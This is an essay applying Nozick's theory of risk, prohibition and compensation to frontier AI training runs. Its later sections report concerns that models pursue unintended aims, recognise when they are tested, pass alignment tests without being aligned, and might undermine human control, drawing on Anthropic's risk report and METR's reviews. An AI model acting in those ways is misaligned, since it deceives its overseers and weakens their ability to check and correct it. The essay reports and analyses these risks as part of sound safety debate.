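# Risk, Prohibition and Compensation: Nozick's Theory Applied to AI Development

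## What are rights and compensation in Nozick's theory?

Robert Nozick (1938–2002) was an American philosopher at Harvard University, best known for defending libertarianism, the view that individual rights leave the state very little room to act. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) argued that a minimal state, which protects people against force, theft and fraud and enforces their contracts, is legitimate, but that any larger state violates rights. To reach that conclusion, he had to address when people may stop someone from doing something that might but need not harm them, and what they owe that person if they do. Most of his answer is in the book's fourth chapter, "Prohibition, Compensation, and Risk", and relies on the concepts of rights, boundaries and compensation.

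### Rights as side constraints

In Nozick's theory, people have rights before any government or contract grants them. These are negative rights, which forbid killing, assaulting or robbing a person but don't entitle that person to anyone's help. Nozick calls them side constraints because they limit what each person may do to others. Someone who instead treated respect for rights as a goal would try to minimize the total number of violations, a position Nozick calls a "utilitarianism of rights" (p. 28). Suppose a mob is about to burn down a neighbourhood, and an official can calm it by punishing a man he knows to be innocent. If respect for rights is a goal, the official should punish him, since one violation would prevent many. If rights are side constraints, the official may not violate the innocent man's rights, even to stop the mob from violating the rights of others.

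Nozick's reason is that people are separate. A dental patient accepts pain now to avoid worse pain later, so the person who suffers also gains. When a society sacrifices one member for the rest, there is no larger being whose gain balances the loss. The victim gets nothing back, and "his is the only life he has" (p. 33).

Nozick concedes in the preface that he has no precise theory of what rights rest on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* identifies a missing step in his argument. He needs to show both that gains to some people do not cancel losses to others and that whoever imposes the loss wrongs the loser, but he argues mainly for the first claim. In a footnote on page 30, he also declines to settle whether side constraints give way when the alternative is "catastrophic moral horror". Most moral arguments can set that question aside, but it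 is central to arguments about AI disasters. Because Nozick leaves it open, nobody can fairly cite him in support of either answer.

### Boundaries and consent

Nozick pictures a line drawn around each person in "moral space" (p. 57). A person's rights determine where the line runs, and an act that enters the enclosed area is a boundary crossing. A surgeon and a mugger may both cut someone with a knife, but the surgeon wrongs no one because the patient's consent opens the boundary. Nozick goes further on consent than John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher whose account of natural rights he otherwise follows. Locke thought that people could not license others to kill them, since they had no right to kill themselves. Nozick thinks people may permit anything to be done to themselves unless they have promised a third party otherwise.

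Many harmful acts do not cross the boundary of anyone's rights. A baker who opens a better shop across the road from an old one may ruin it, but the old shop's owner had no right to his customers. According to a footnote on page 67, the question of prohibiting an act arises only if the act crosses the boundary of someone's rights.

### Full and market compensation

On page 59, Nozick asks the two questions that organise the chapter: why any act should be forbidden if the person who does it compensates the victims, and why any boundary crossing should be permitted without the victim's prior consent. He uses forbidding an act to mean attaching a penalty to it on top of the compensation.

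Full compensation leaves the victim no worse off than if the act had not happened. Nozick assumes a reasonably prudent victim, so a homeowner who lets a small leak ruin the whole house cannot claim for all the damage. Market compensation is the price the victim would have obtained by bargaining in advance, and it is usually higher than full compensation.

Suppose a film crew wants to use a private garden for a day. The crew would pay up to $n, say $1,000, and the owner would accept no less than $m, say $300. Because n is at least as large as m, they can agree on a price that satisfies both and divide a gain of n − m, or $700. At a price p, the crew gains n − p and the owner gains p − m. If they settle on $600, the crew gains $400 and the owner gains $300.

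If the crew climbs over the fence, films all day, and pays full compensation afterwards, it pays the owner $300, which is exactly enough to put him back where he was. He gains nothing, and the crew keeps the entire $700.

| | Crew's gain | Owner's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Bargain beforehand at $600 (market compensation) | $400 | $300 |
| Cross first, pay $300 afterwards (full compensation) | $700 | $0 |

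Nozick's first reason for forbidding acts even when their victims receive compensation is that a general rule of "cross now, compensate later" always gives the whole gain to the buyer. He thinks nobody has an acceptable theory of a fair price, but nobody has given a reason why the buyer should always get the whole gain either.

If a court allowed the crossing and ordered market compensation, it would have to guess what two people would have agreed to in a negotiation that never took place. The best way to find out is to make them negotiate, which means forbidding the crossing until the owner consents. Nozick also rejects a compromise on which full compensation is enough when the damage is a side effect, and market prices apply only when somebody uses another's property as an input. He replies on page 64 that a place to dump side effects is itself a resource with a price. The reply was presumably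 aimed at polluters, but it also applies to any firm whose work endangers strangers, because the firm uses their exposure without paying for it.

On pages 84 to 86, Nozick limits the argument to exchanges in which each side gets something from the other. A householder who pays a neighbour not to endanger him ends up no better off than if the neighbour had never existed, so there is no joint gain to share. Blackmail is the standard case, because the victim values the blackmailer's silence but would have been just as well off without the blackmailer. People who are stopped from endangering others therefore cannot demand whatever price they might have extracted for stopping. Nozick's principle of compensation requires that people disadvantaged by a ban on acts that only might harm others receive something for it, but it uses a lower measure than that price.

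Nozick permits some boundary crossings without consent because getting consent beforehand is sometimes impractical. A motorist cannot know in advance which pedestrian he will injure, and asking every possible victim might cost more than all driving is worth. Such acts are allowed, with compensation afterwards, if their benefits are large enough and they do not spread fear, which Nozick treats as a separate ground for prohibition. He admits on page 73 that he has no precise rule for how large the benefits must be.

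Some readers find chapter 4 hard to reconcile with the earlier chapters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the difficulty using the legal distinction between a property rule, which lets an owner refuse, and a liability rule, which lets others take what they want if they pay for the loss. Nozick introduces rights as if a property rule protected them, since individuals are "inviolable". In chapter 4 he seems to start from a liability rule and add a veto only where payment would be impossible or unfair. He partly recognizes the problem on page 71, where he remarks that a system that lets people cross others' boundaries if they pay "embodies the use of persons as means". The objection seems right as far as it goes, and it matters here because the two rules lead to different verdicts on a company that offers to pay for whatever damage it does.

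### The story behind the theory of risk

Nozick begins, as Locke did, with a state of nature in which people have rights but no government. Each person may defend himself and punish those who wrong him, but people favor themselves when judging their own cases, which leads to feuds. They therefore hire protective agencies, firms that enforce their clients' rights. Because the value of protection depends on how strong an agency is relative to the others, customers move to the strongest one until a single agency, or a federation with common courts, dominates the territory. A few independents don't join and continue to punish wrongdoers by their own methods. Some of these methods are unreliable, such as consulting tea leaves in Nozick's example, and could lead to the punishment of an innocent client, so the dominant agency forbids independents to use them on its clients. The ban leaves the independents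 unable to deter those clients from wronging them. The clients therefore owe the independents compensation, and the least expensive way to provide it is to protect them as well. The dominant agency now controls the use of force in the territory and protects even people who never signed up, which makes it a minimal state, although nobody intended to create one.

The ban is the difficult step, because the man with the tea leaves may be right about who robbed him. If he is, the thief he punishes has little to complain about, and the agency can object only that his method is too likely to go wrong. The agency also can't claim any special authority, because Nozick insists on page 89 that it has only the rights its clients held as individuals and passed on to it. Nozick therefore needed to explain when one private person may stop another from doing something that only might violate rights, and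 he developed his theory of risk to do so.

Anyone who borrows the theory is relying on a principle that Nozick built to get past one obstacle. He says on page 87 that he is "not completely comfortable" relying on it without having worked out its details. Because of this origin, a state may stop a dangerous project on Nozick's grounds only if the people in danger had the right to stop it themselves.

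### Nozick, Rothbard and the non-aggression principle

Nozick was arguing against individualist anarchists, above all the economist Murray Rothbard, and he credits a long conversation with Rothbard for his interest in the subject. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rothbard accused even a minimal state of violating rights in two ways, by taxing people and by suppressing rival protective agencies. The first charge doesn't apply to Nozick's version of the state, which sells its services and forces nobody to subscribe. Nozick uses his theory of risk to answer the second charge, which does apply.

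Many libertarians state their position as the non-aggression principle, that nobody may start the use of force against another's person or property. Nozick accepts a constraint of this sort, which he derives from the separateness of persons, so he and Rothbard do not disagree over the principle itself. But we need to know what rights people have before we can tell who the aggressor is. On page 34, Nozick describes an innocent man whom somebody has thrown down a well on top of you, and who will crush you unless you destroy him first. A bare ban on aggression does not settle whether you may. The same difficulty arises more commonly with risk, because the ban does not settle whether it is aggression to expose a stranger to one chance in a thousand of injury, or to prevent someone from doing so. Rothbard and Nozick could therefore both condemn all aggression and still disagree about the independents.

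### Why frontier AI raises the question

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. Its decisions affect many people who have no contract with it, some of whom may never use its products. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025, letting them revise their ratings after seeing one another's reasoning. The experts judged that developers of general-purpose AI, governments, regulators and standards bodies were most responsible for dealing with the risks, and that users and the affected public were most exposed to them. A developer that slows down for safety bears the losses from the delay, while most of the benefit goes to other people.

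The harms the experts rated most severe were dangerous capabilities in AI models, reckless competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. If companies and governments carry on as they are, the average expert put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at about 21% each for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks. With practical, affordable precautions, both estimates fell to 12%.

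These are averages of opinion, and "catastrophe" includes any event that causes more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. They are not estimates of human extinction. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a much stricter threshold, in one case 800 million deaths, produced figures between 0.01% and 0.35% for the same date.

Nozick's terms divide this list in a way the survey does not. A cyberattack that empties bank accounts crosses boundaries, and money could in principle repair the loss. An engineered epidemic also crosses boundaries, but no payment can compensate the people it kills. A company that grows very powerful by selling a better product may, like the new baker, cross no boundary, and in Nozick's view its power alone gives nobody a right to stop it. When an AI project does threaten to cross boundaries, it is usually not certain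 to do so, and the people it puts at risk have not said what compensation they would accept.

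## When does exposing someone to a risk violate their rights?

Shooting a pedestrian violates his rights, but driving past him normally does not, even though every car trip carries some chance of killing someone. On page 74, Nozick asks how small a chance of violating a person's rights can itself be a violation. He finds it hard to imagine how the natural-rights tradition, to which both he and Locke belong, could give a principled answer. This is awkward for a theory in which rights are boundaries, because its supporters cannot say exactly where the boundaries are.

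### The expected-harm cutoff

Probability alone would make a poor test, because one chance in ten of a bruise is much less serious than one chance in ten of death. Nozick therefore considers a cutoff in expected harm, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. An act would violate a person's rights if

probability of harm × size of harm ≥ v

where v is some fixed value, the same for all acts.

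The natural choice for v is the smallest harm that violates someone's rights when it is certain to happen. But the natural-rights tradition recognizes no minimum. Stealing even a penny or a pin violates the owner's rights, so v can be no more than one cent. If a life is worth $10 million, a one-in-a-billion chance of death has an expected cost of one cent, which is enough to reach the cutoff, so the rule forbids nearly everything people do near one another.

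Raising v creates the opposite problem. A cutoff of $100 would let people drive, but it would also let a thief take $99 from anyone. Someone who kept the penny cutoff for losses that are certain and used $100 for risks would have to explain why a certain loss should count ten thousand times as heavily as a risk with the same expected loss.

The cutoff also gives a strange result for AI. Imagine a training run with a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster that kills a billion of the world's eight billion people, with everyone equally likely to die. Each person's chance of dying is then one in eight million. The table compares this run with other acts, including a car trip that has a one-in-ten-million chance of killing a particular pedestrian.

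| Act | Chance of death for each person at risk | Expected harm to that person |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing a penny | None | $0.01 |
| Imaginary car trip | 1 in 10 million | $1.00 |
| Imaginary training run | 1 in 8 million | $1.25 |
| Russian roulette, one bullet in six chambers | 1 in 6 | About $1.7 million |

For any one person, the training run is about as dangerous as the car trip, but its expected death toll is 1,000. The cutoff doesn't reflect this toll because it is based on harm to one person at a time. A follower of Nozick can't easily fix this by adding everyone's risks together, since Nozick insists that there is no larger being who bears the total.

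Nozick suspected that probability was the wrong thing to measure. He writes that a society might consider mining and railways valuable enough to allow, yet ban compulsory Russian roulette with a many-chambered gun, even if all of them put a passer-by in the same danger. In a footnote on page 75, he suggests building a theory on a consideration other than probability. Such a theory might forbid one act and permit another with a higher expected harm. He adds that nobody had yet produced a satisfactory theory of this kind.

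### The charge of paralysis

One way to avoid choosing a number is to say that every risk violates rights unless the person at risk agrees to it. David Sobel's *Self-Ownership and the Conflation Problem* (2013) explains what this would mean for people who believe that we each fully own our bodies. Smoke from a fire eventually comes down somewhere, with a small risk of irritating a stranger's skin. If owning their skin protects people against that risk as firmly as against assault, nobody may light a fire without the consent of everyone it might affect. Sobel credits the philosopher Peter Railton with pressing the problem, and thinks Nozick changed his view considerably to avoid it.

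The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff made a similar complaint in 1977. He claimed that Nozick's rights, applied consistently, would leave people "unable to lift a finger" (quoted in Jared Warren, *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*, 2026). Wolff thought that Nozick saw this and compromised, and that after the first compromise Nozick could rely only on intuition to decide where to stop.

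If, on the other hand, only actual harm counts, a man who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger and hits an empty chamber has done the stranger no wrong. A theory of rights therefore seems to forbid either far too much or far too little. According to Warren, Dennis McKerlie argued in 1986 that natural-rights theorists cannot successfully make exceptions for risky acts, which would leave them with only these two options.

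The libertarian philosopher Eric Mack tries to escape this problem with the idea of "elbow room". He argues that rights exist so that people can run their own lives, which they couldn't do if ordinary living violated other people's rights. People must therefore put up with some minor intrusions from one another. This seems a sensible reply to the problem of smoke, and it is the kind of consideration Nozick was looking for, because it doesn't depend on finding a specific probability at which a risk starts to violate rights.

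The elbow room argument helps AI companies less than it helps drivers. A ban on fires or cars would leave almost everyone unable to live normally, while a ban on one dangerous training run would stop one company from doing one thing. The company therefore can't defend the run by saying that life would be impossible without it. But this doesn't settle how dangerous the run must be before others may forbid it.

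### Forbid the act, pay the victims, or pay everyone at risk

Even without a clear boundary, people have to do something about risky acts. Nozick lists three possibilities on pages 75 and 76:

- **Prohibition.** Others may punish the act, even if the person who does it pays for any damage or turns out to have harmed nobody.
- **Payment to victims.** The person may act, but must compensate anyone whose boundary the act actually crosses.
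- **Payment for exposure.** The person may act, but must compensate everyone who faced the risk, whether or not it harmed them.

Paying people for exposure to risk makes most sense if imposing a risk is itself a boundary crossing. Nozick thinks it would be fairer than the legal scholar Charles Fried's proposal, under which people would allow one another to impose normal risks. But working out who had endangered whom, and by how much, would be enormously expensive, and paying victims is far easier to administer.

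Nozick points out that people can convert payment for exposure into payment to victims, and vice versa. Suppose a factory exposes 1,000 neighbours to a one-in-a-thousand chance of an injury that would cost $50,000 to put right. Each neighbour's expected loss is $50, so under payment for exposure the factory gives each of them $50. If they pool the money, they have $50,000, enough to compensate the one person whom the factory will injure on average.

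Suppose the factory has to pay only the people it injures. A neighbour can sell his right to that payment to a company that buys many such rights. The company will offer at most $50, and how much less depends on interest rates and how many competitors it has. If all the neighbours sell, each is paid for facing the risk, whether or not he is injured. This works even for deaths, because a neighbour can sell in advance the payment that would otherwise go to his estate. Nozick admits a drawback. A neighbour who sells his claim for $45 and then loses a hand has only the $45, while the company collects the $50,000.

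In *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, a doctoral thesis on Nozick's treatment of risk, Rabinowitz (1978) noticed that the list omits an obvious possibility. The factory could pay everyone for the risk and then pay the injured again for their injuries. Nozick compares payment for exposure to the higher wages for dangerous jobs, but a worker would probably insist on both the extra wages and compensation for an accident. The worker can also refuse the job, whereas under payment for exposure a neighbour who doesn't want to live with the factory's risk must either take whatever sum somebody has set or move away at his own expense.

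Neither conversion works for the imaginary training run. If the developer paid all eight billion people $1.25 each and they pooled the money, the fund would hold $10 billion. If the disaster then killed a billion people, each one's estate would get $10. The reverse conversion fails because a company would pay $1.25 for someone's claim only if it expected the developer to be able to pay. The developer would owe $10 million for each death, or $10 quadrillion in total, far more than all the wealth in the world. Nozick's arithmetic works for accidents that strike a few people at a time. When a disaster strikes everyone together, the choice of scheme matters a great deal, and neither scheme can do what it does for the factory's neighbours.

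### Waiting for an attack

Rothbard, Nozick's main anarchist opponent, thought that people should not weigh probabilities at all. In a chapter of *The Ethics of Liberty*, also published as Mises Daily's *The Right to Self-Defense*, he argues that people may use force only against an actual invasion of their person or property, or against a threat that is "palpable, immediate, and direct". The other person must already have begun an overt act, such as pulling out a gun and demanding a wallet; an angry look from across the street is not enough. Anyone who uses force in self-defense has the burden of proving that the aggression had begun.

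Rothbard worried that a looser standard would excuse almost any restriction. Supporters of the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s argued that the ban was a form of self-defense because drinking made people more likely to commit crimes. One could argue in the same way that the state should make everyone take vitamins, because people who lack them become irritable and irritable people commit more crimes. Rothbard answered the complaint that his own rule leaves people in danger by saying that the law cannot remove risk, only move it from one person to another. A rule that makes people wait for an attack puts the victims of real attackers in more danger, but it protects everyone else from nervous people who shoot first.

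The history of alcohol prohibition gives this worry some force. But the drinker and the irritable man will harm someone only if they later choose to commit a crime, while a leaking gas tank can blow up the house next door without any such choice. Rothbard's examples show why it is dangerous to punish people for crimes they might decide to commit, but not that a neighbour has to wait for the tank to explode before having the leak stopped.

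Under Rothbard's standard, nobody may stop the training run. The engineers who start it have not attacked or threatened anyone, and they hope nothing goes wrong. Force would become permissible only when the model, or somebody using it, began an attack, which could be too late in a fast-moving disaster. Rothbard would then hold the people who caused the harm strictly liable, so they would have to pay however careful they had been, but most of the people owed compensation would be dead.

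Warren largely agrees with Rothbard and tries to tighten his standard using the everyday idea of an aggressive action. An armed robber who tries to enter a house has started to cross a boundary, while known robbers who meet for pizza have only made a future crossing more likely. Warren thinks these differ in kind, and he refuses to define aggression by a level of probability. His standard handles some uncertainty well. A homeowner may defend himself without being sure that the robber's gun is real and loaded with the safety catch off, because anyone could reasonably judge that an attack was under way.

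In a footnote, Warren concedes that his test would not obviously cover drunk driving or dangerous science experiments. This is a serious gap, because a training run that might kill a billion people is a dangerous experiment. Almost everyone believes that the police may pull over a drunk driver before he hits somebody, so if the idea of aggression can't explain why, something else must justify stopping people.

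Warren imagines a Professor Evil, who builds a machine that will destroy reality at the press of a button. He thinks it would be acceptable to kill a mad scientist to save the world, and he believes the idea of aggression can explain much of this. An AI developer is a harder case, since it may be building something just as destructive while hoping to cure diseases or make money. Warren also notes that natural-rights theorists disagree about whether an imminent catastrophe can justify crossing someone's boundary. Even those who say it can would have trouble calling a one-in-a-million chance imminent.

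The gap matters less for Warren's purpose, which is to show that Nozick failed to justify the state. But someone deciding whether a training run may go ahead needs an answer and would have to find it elsewhere.

### Do people have a right against risk itself?

People may have a right not to be put at risk by others, in addition to their right not to be harmed. Judith Jarvis Thomson (1990) calls this the Risk Thesis in *The Realm of Rights*. She tests it with the example of a landowner who clears his land by throwing a log onto a public highway. A man who walks there every morning sees the log in time and doesn't trip. The landowner seems to have acted wrongly even though he harmed nobody, and a right against risk would explain why.

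Thomson doubts the explanation. The regular walker was not the only person who could have tripped. Another man was in Hong Kong that day, but he might have changed his plans, flown in and walked along the highway. If every risk violates a right, the landowner violated the rights of everyone who could have reached the log. Restricting the right to high risks would exclude the man in Hong Kong, but it requires a threshold for what counts as high. The log could have caused a bruise, a broken arm or a broken neck, each with its own probability, so there is no single probability to compare with the threshold. An actuary could add up the possible harms, each weighted by its probability, but the result is expected harm again, which also needs a cutoff.

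She also rejects the shortcut of counting the risk itself as a harm. A small chance of death isn't a harm just because people may well prefer to get a bruise for certain. If someone plays Russian roulette on a man who never finds out, and the chamber is empty, it is hard to say what harm the man has suffered.

Thomson still thinks the player acted wrongly, because he imposed a high risk of death on another person and nothing in the circumstances made that permissible. She can say this without supposing that he violated any of the victim's rights. The log case differs because the risk to the walker was probably quite small. She thinks throwing the log was wrong mainly because the law forbids it, and the law forbids it partly because the danger would rise sharply if everyone could dump debris on the road. If the town had set aside a stretch of highway for dumping, the landowner could have thrown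 his log there, even if the same man chose to walk there every day.

Warren lists Thomson among the philosophers who accept a right against risk, but Thomson states the thesis without adopting it. He also lists David McCarthy, who does accept such a right. Warren objects to McCarthy's approach because it makes people's rights depend on amounts of harm and their probabilities. The legal philosopher John Oberdiek defends the right differently, arguing that imposing a risk on people takes away safe options they would otherwise have had. A woman who crosses a field full of hidden mines has fewer safe paths than she thinks, even if she misses every mine and never learns about them.

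Oberdiek can answer Thomson's point about the empty chamber, because people can lose safe options without being injured. His argument also seems to fit AI, since nobody could avoid a worldwide disaster by walking somewhere else. But a chance of one in eight million makes each person's options only very slightly less safe. If that violates a right, so does the imaginary car trip, and the problem of paralysis returns.

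Thomson's view avoids this problem, but Nozick's followers may not be able to accept it. She can call the training run wrong if nothing justifies its risk, without identifying anyone whose rights it violates. Nozick also needs rights to explain who may use force, since his state can act only on rights that its clients already had. If the training run violates no one's rights, a Nozickian who agrees that it is wrong may still have to explain what entitles anyone to stop it.

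### Rabinowitz's critique of Nozick's solution

Nozick's own solution, the principle of compensation, lets people forbid a serious enough risk without first deciding whether it violates their rights, as long as they compensate anyone the ban disadvantages. He defends this as the right balance between two positions that each have some merit. One is that dangerous people may be restrained and should get nothing. The other is that nobody has a right to restrain them, since they might never hurt anyone, so they should get full compensation if they are restrained.

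Rabinowitz thinks this solution is "radically mistaken". He focuses on what he calls non-aggressive risky acts, such as driving, which serve legitimate purposes but endanger others. Nozick treats each of these acts as a separate encounter between two people in a world without government, but in real life people who endanger others are also endangered by them. Rabinowitz argues that a fair solution has to consider everyone's risks together, partly because many acts that are harmless enough on their own can add up to a serious danger.

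He finds no reason in Nozick's basic commitments to judge each act separately. The principle that no person is a resource for others seems, if anything, to favour more protection for people at risk. The presumption in favour of liberty gives people a reason to want few restrictions on their own acts, but also a reason to want protection from risk, since liberty is worth less to someone who constantly fears that another person's accident will ruin his plans.

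Rabinowitz also shows that the principle of compensation gives odd results when some people are rich and others poor. If very poor people move next to a factory whose manufacturing process frightens them, they may order the owner to change the process or close down. They owe him nothing, because a man with his business skills can find other work and so isn't disadvantaged in Nozick's sense. But if a group of poor people opens a factory with the same process to escape poverty, the neighbours may stop them only by paying them enough to escape it some other way. That would cost so much that the neighbours will probably have to live with the danger. How much risk people may impose on others therefore depends on how much money they have. On the same reasoning, a wealthy frontier developer could be forced to stop a training run without compensation, while people who needed an identical run to escape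 poverty could demand payment before stopping it.

Nozick's principle also seems to allow any single person to forbid any act that puts him in fear for his life, as long as he compensates the people whom the ban disadvantages. Rabinowitz calls this result untenable, but expects that people would seldom use the power against ordinary risks, because they would have to announce the ban, enforce it and pay for it, and others might retaliate by banning their risky acts. These deterrents are weaker against frontier AI developers, because there are only a few of them and a frightened person would owe them little or nothing if the developers could make a living in other ways. In principle, then, one frightened person could stop a training run that everyone else wanted.

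Rabinowitz would replace Nozick's principle with a test for public rules. The rules should keep each person's risk of a boundary crossing below a specified level, and guarantee compensation to people whose boundaries are crossed and to people whom a ban disadvantages. If several sets of rules meet these requirements, the best is the one that does the most good overall. He thinks only officials chosen by a just procedure, perhaps a democratic one, have the right to publish and enforce such rules.

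This approach handles the training run better than the expected-harm cutoff does. When officials compare rules by how much good they do, they can count all 1,000 expected deaths, so they can restrict the run more tightly than the car trip even though each person's risk is about the same. Rabinowitz doesn't give a number for the specified level of risk, but officials could choose one, much as they choose a speed limit, without claiming that people's natural rights determine it. Thomson, who supervised his thesis, similarly relied on public rules to explain why throwing the log was wrong.

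Nozick would object that officials can't have a right to use force unless individuals had that right before there was a state. Rabinowitz replies that Nozick never gives a good reason to accept this restriction when dealing with risk. An anarchist such as Rothbard would be unlikely to give it up, since it is one of his main reasons for rejecting the state. Other libertarians have less reason to keep it, because Rabinowitz's argument requires only that Nozick's minimal state use democratic procedures to decide who may set its rules about risk, not that the state be any larger.

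## What if nobody knows how large the risk is?

Officials who follow Rabinowitz's approach can compare a training run with a car trip only if they know roughly how dangerous each one is. They have a century of accident records for cars but nothing similar for frontier AI, and the one-in-a-million chance of disaster in the imaginary training run was not based on evidence. Nozick faced a version of this problem with the independents, because the dominant agency may not know how often their methods of punishment go wrong. His answer does not require anyone to estimate the risk.

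### Methods that nobody knows to be safe

On page 88, Nozick gives two reasons for forbidding an independent's method. People may know that it is dangerous, as with the tea leaves, or they may not know that it is safe. By danger he means the chance of punishing an innocent person or punishing a guilty one too harshly. A method that lets too many guilty people go is also unreliable, but nobody may forbid it for that reason. Others may stop even a man who consults tea leaves once every ten years. He frightens almost nobody, so public fear can't be the reason for stopping him.

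Even when people know how often a method goes wrong, they must decide what error rate is acceptable. Any court can punish fewer innocent people by punishing fewer people. Nozick imagines adding a lottery to a court, so that only one in ten of those it convicts is punished (p. 96). An innocent person's chance of punishment falls by 90%, but so does a guilty person's, which makes crime less risky to commit. People will weigh the dangers of wrongful punishment and crime differently. Nozick concludes that nobody may forbid a method merely because it is slightly riskier than their own. People must tolerate methods in the "neighborhood" of theirs, but may forbid far riskier ones (pp. 97–98).

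AI developers face a similar trade-off. Longer testing may prevent a disaster, but it also delays any medicines the model would help discover. On Nozick's reasoning, a government could not forbid a training run just because the developer spent five months on safety tests and officials would have preferred six.

For unknown methods, Nozick relies on a procedural right, a right about how others decide what to do to a person. Each person is entitled to enough information to show that a method about to be used on him is reliable and fair, or at least no worse than others in use (p. 102). Others can publish this information or give it to him directly, and he may resist until they do. If he then finds the method acceptable, he must submit to it, though an innocent man may still resist the verdict.

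Nozick does not let the agency punish people merely for using a method it has not approved in advance. If individuals had that right, a criminal could refuse to approve any method and then punish whoever punished him (p. 101).

### The epistemic principle of border crossing

Procedural rights leave a gap in the argument. Reading tea leaves may happen to identify the real thief, who then has little to complain about. If he has no right to be judged by a reliable method, he has no such right to transfer to his agency, which then seems to have no grounds for protecting him.

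Nozick fills the gap by looking at what the punisher knew. He compares the punisher to someone who takes an object from a thief without knowing it was stolen (p. 106). If anyone may take stolen goods from a thief, the taker has not violated the thief's rights, but he has still acted wrongly because he did not know he was entitled to take the object.

The general rule is what Nozick calls an epistemic principle of border crossing, "epistemic" meaning that it concerns knowledge. Let A be an act, Q a person, and C a condition. In the version Nozick relies on (pp. 106–107), a person may not do A if both of the following are true:

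1. He knows that A would violate Q's rights unless C holds.
2. He has not ascertained that C holds by being in the best feasible position to find out.

Nozick starts with a stronger version of the rule, which forbids A to anyone who does not know that C holds. He then limits the rule to people who know that the act needs a justification, which excuses those who have no reason to suspect a problem. He also requires them to ascertain that C holds from the best feasible position, rather than to know it, which avoids the worry that nobody truly knows anything.

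In the case of punishment, A is punishing Q and C is Q's guilt. Everyone knows that punishing an innocent person violates his rights. Someone who relies only on tea leaves is not in the best feasible position to find out whether Q is guilty, so he may not punish Q, even if Q is guilty. If he does, others may punish him. They don't have to prove that Q was innocent, only that the punisher acted without adequate grounds. Because the burden of knowledge falls on whoever wants to act, they too must be in the best feasible position to establish this.

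This gives Nozick a possible answer to the question Thomson's view raised about who may stop an act that is wrong but violates nobody's rights. On page 107 he accepts that the unreliable punisher violates no right of the guilty man, yet says anyone may punish the punisher. If starting a dangerous training run without adequate grounds is wrong in the same way, people could stop it without first proving that risk itself violates rights. But Nozick does not explain where this right to punish comes from. He also admits he is unsure whether to focus on the punisher, and that his argument would be easier if the guilty man had a procedural right after all.

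### What experts know about the danger

For frontier AI, C would be something like "this model will not kill people who never agreed to the risk". Experts are far from establishing that. The 21.5% average that Saeri and colleagues found for a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities has a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. The interval describes uncertainty about the panel's average, so its narrowness doesn't show that the experts agreed. If half of them had answered 1% and the other half 42%, the average would still have been 21.5%. If the interval was calculated in the usual way from 100 answers, the standard deviation of those answers would be about 24 percentage points, more than the average itself.

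The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks in the survey at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if companies and governments carry on as they are. Forecasters in a separate tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. Much of the gap arises because the two groups answered questions about different events over different periods. Saeri and colleagues also warn that the experts in their own survey may have imagined different routes to catastrophe from one another.

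Evidence about particular models is more useful, because a developer can test them. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, assessed the danger from misalignment in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. Misalignment occurs when a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from the models it had in mid-July as low. It had previously rated the risk "very low", according to a cybersecurity blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

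Anthropic's case rested on eight claims, including that its models were very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affected all their behaviour. If they did, Anthropic thought it only "somewhat likely" that its precautions would limit the harm. It also acknowledged that models may recognize tests more often than it believed, and that dangerous abilities may appear suddenly as models grow.

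METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed this part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

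METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk being low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because alignment training or safeguards had made them safe. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

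The doubt about Anthropic's methods matters a great deal, because a reassuring test result means little if a dangerous model would probably have produced it too. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a model's risk is high. A set of tests gives a reassuring result 95% of the time when the risk is low, and 80% of the time when it is high. After a reassuring result, the chance that the risk is high is

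(0.10 × 0.80) ÷ (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 8.6%

The tests have barely changed the chance that the model is high-risk. If they had given a reassuring result for a high-risk model only 10% of the time, the same result would have reduced that chance to about 1.2%.

METR reached similarly mixed conclusions about the separate risk that AI might automate research and development and so speed up progress dangerously. In a May review of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) agreed that this risk was very low, but largely because of other evidence, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again accepted that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible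 that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

A developer can reasonably cite these reviews as evidence that its current models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but not that its next ones will be safe, because limited capability will be a weaker reason for confidence once the models are more capable.

### Does the principle apply to building things?

The problem extends beyond Anthropic. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who worked on one of METR's investigations, argues that there is no settled way to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Cotra (2026) adds in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no company makes public safety claims that cover all the important questions. Good scores on alignment tests may show only that training has taught a model to do well on those tests. Every frontier model is "not known to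 be safe" if that phrase means that nobody can confidently rule out a disaster.

That description also fits many other activities, and Nozick designed his principle for punishment. Locking someone up violates his rights unless his guilt justifies it. Cooking dinner needs no such justification, though it could violate the neighbours' rights if the stove exploded. But we can always restate this as "cooking dinner would violate the neighbours' rights unless the stove is safe", and the principle then seems to require an inspection before every meal. Applied this broadly, the principle would bring back the paralysis Wolff complained about.

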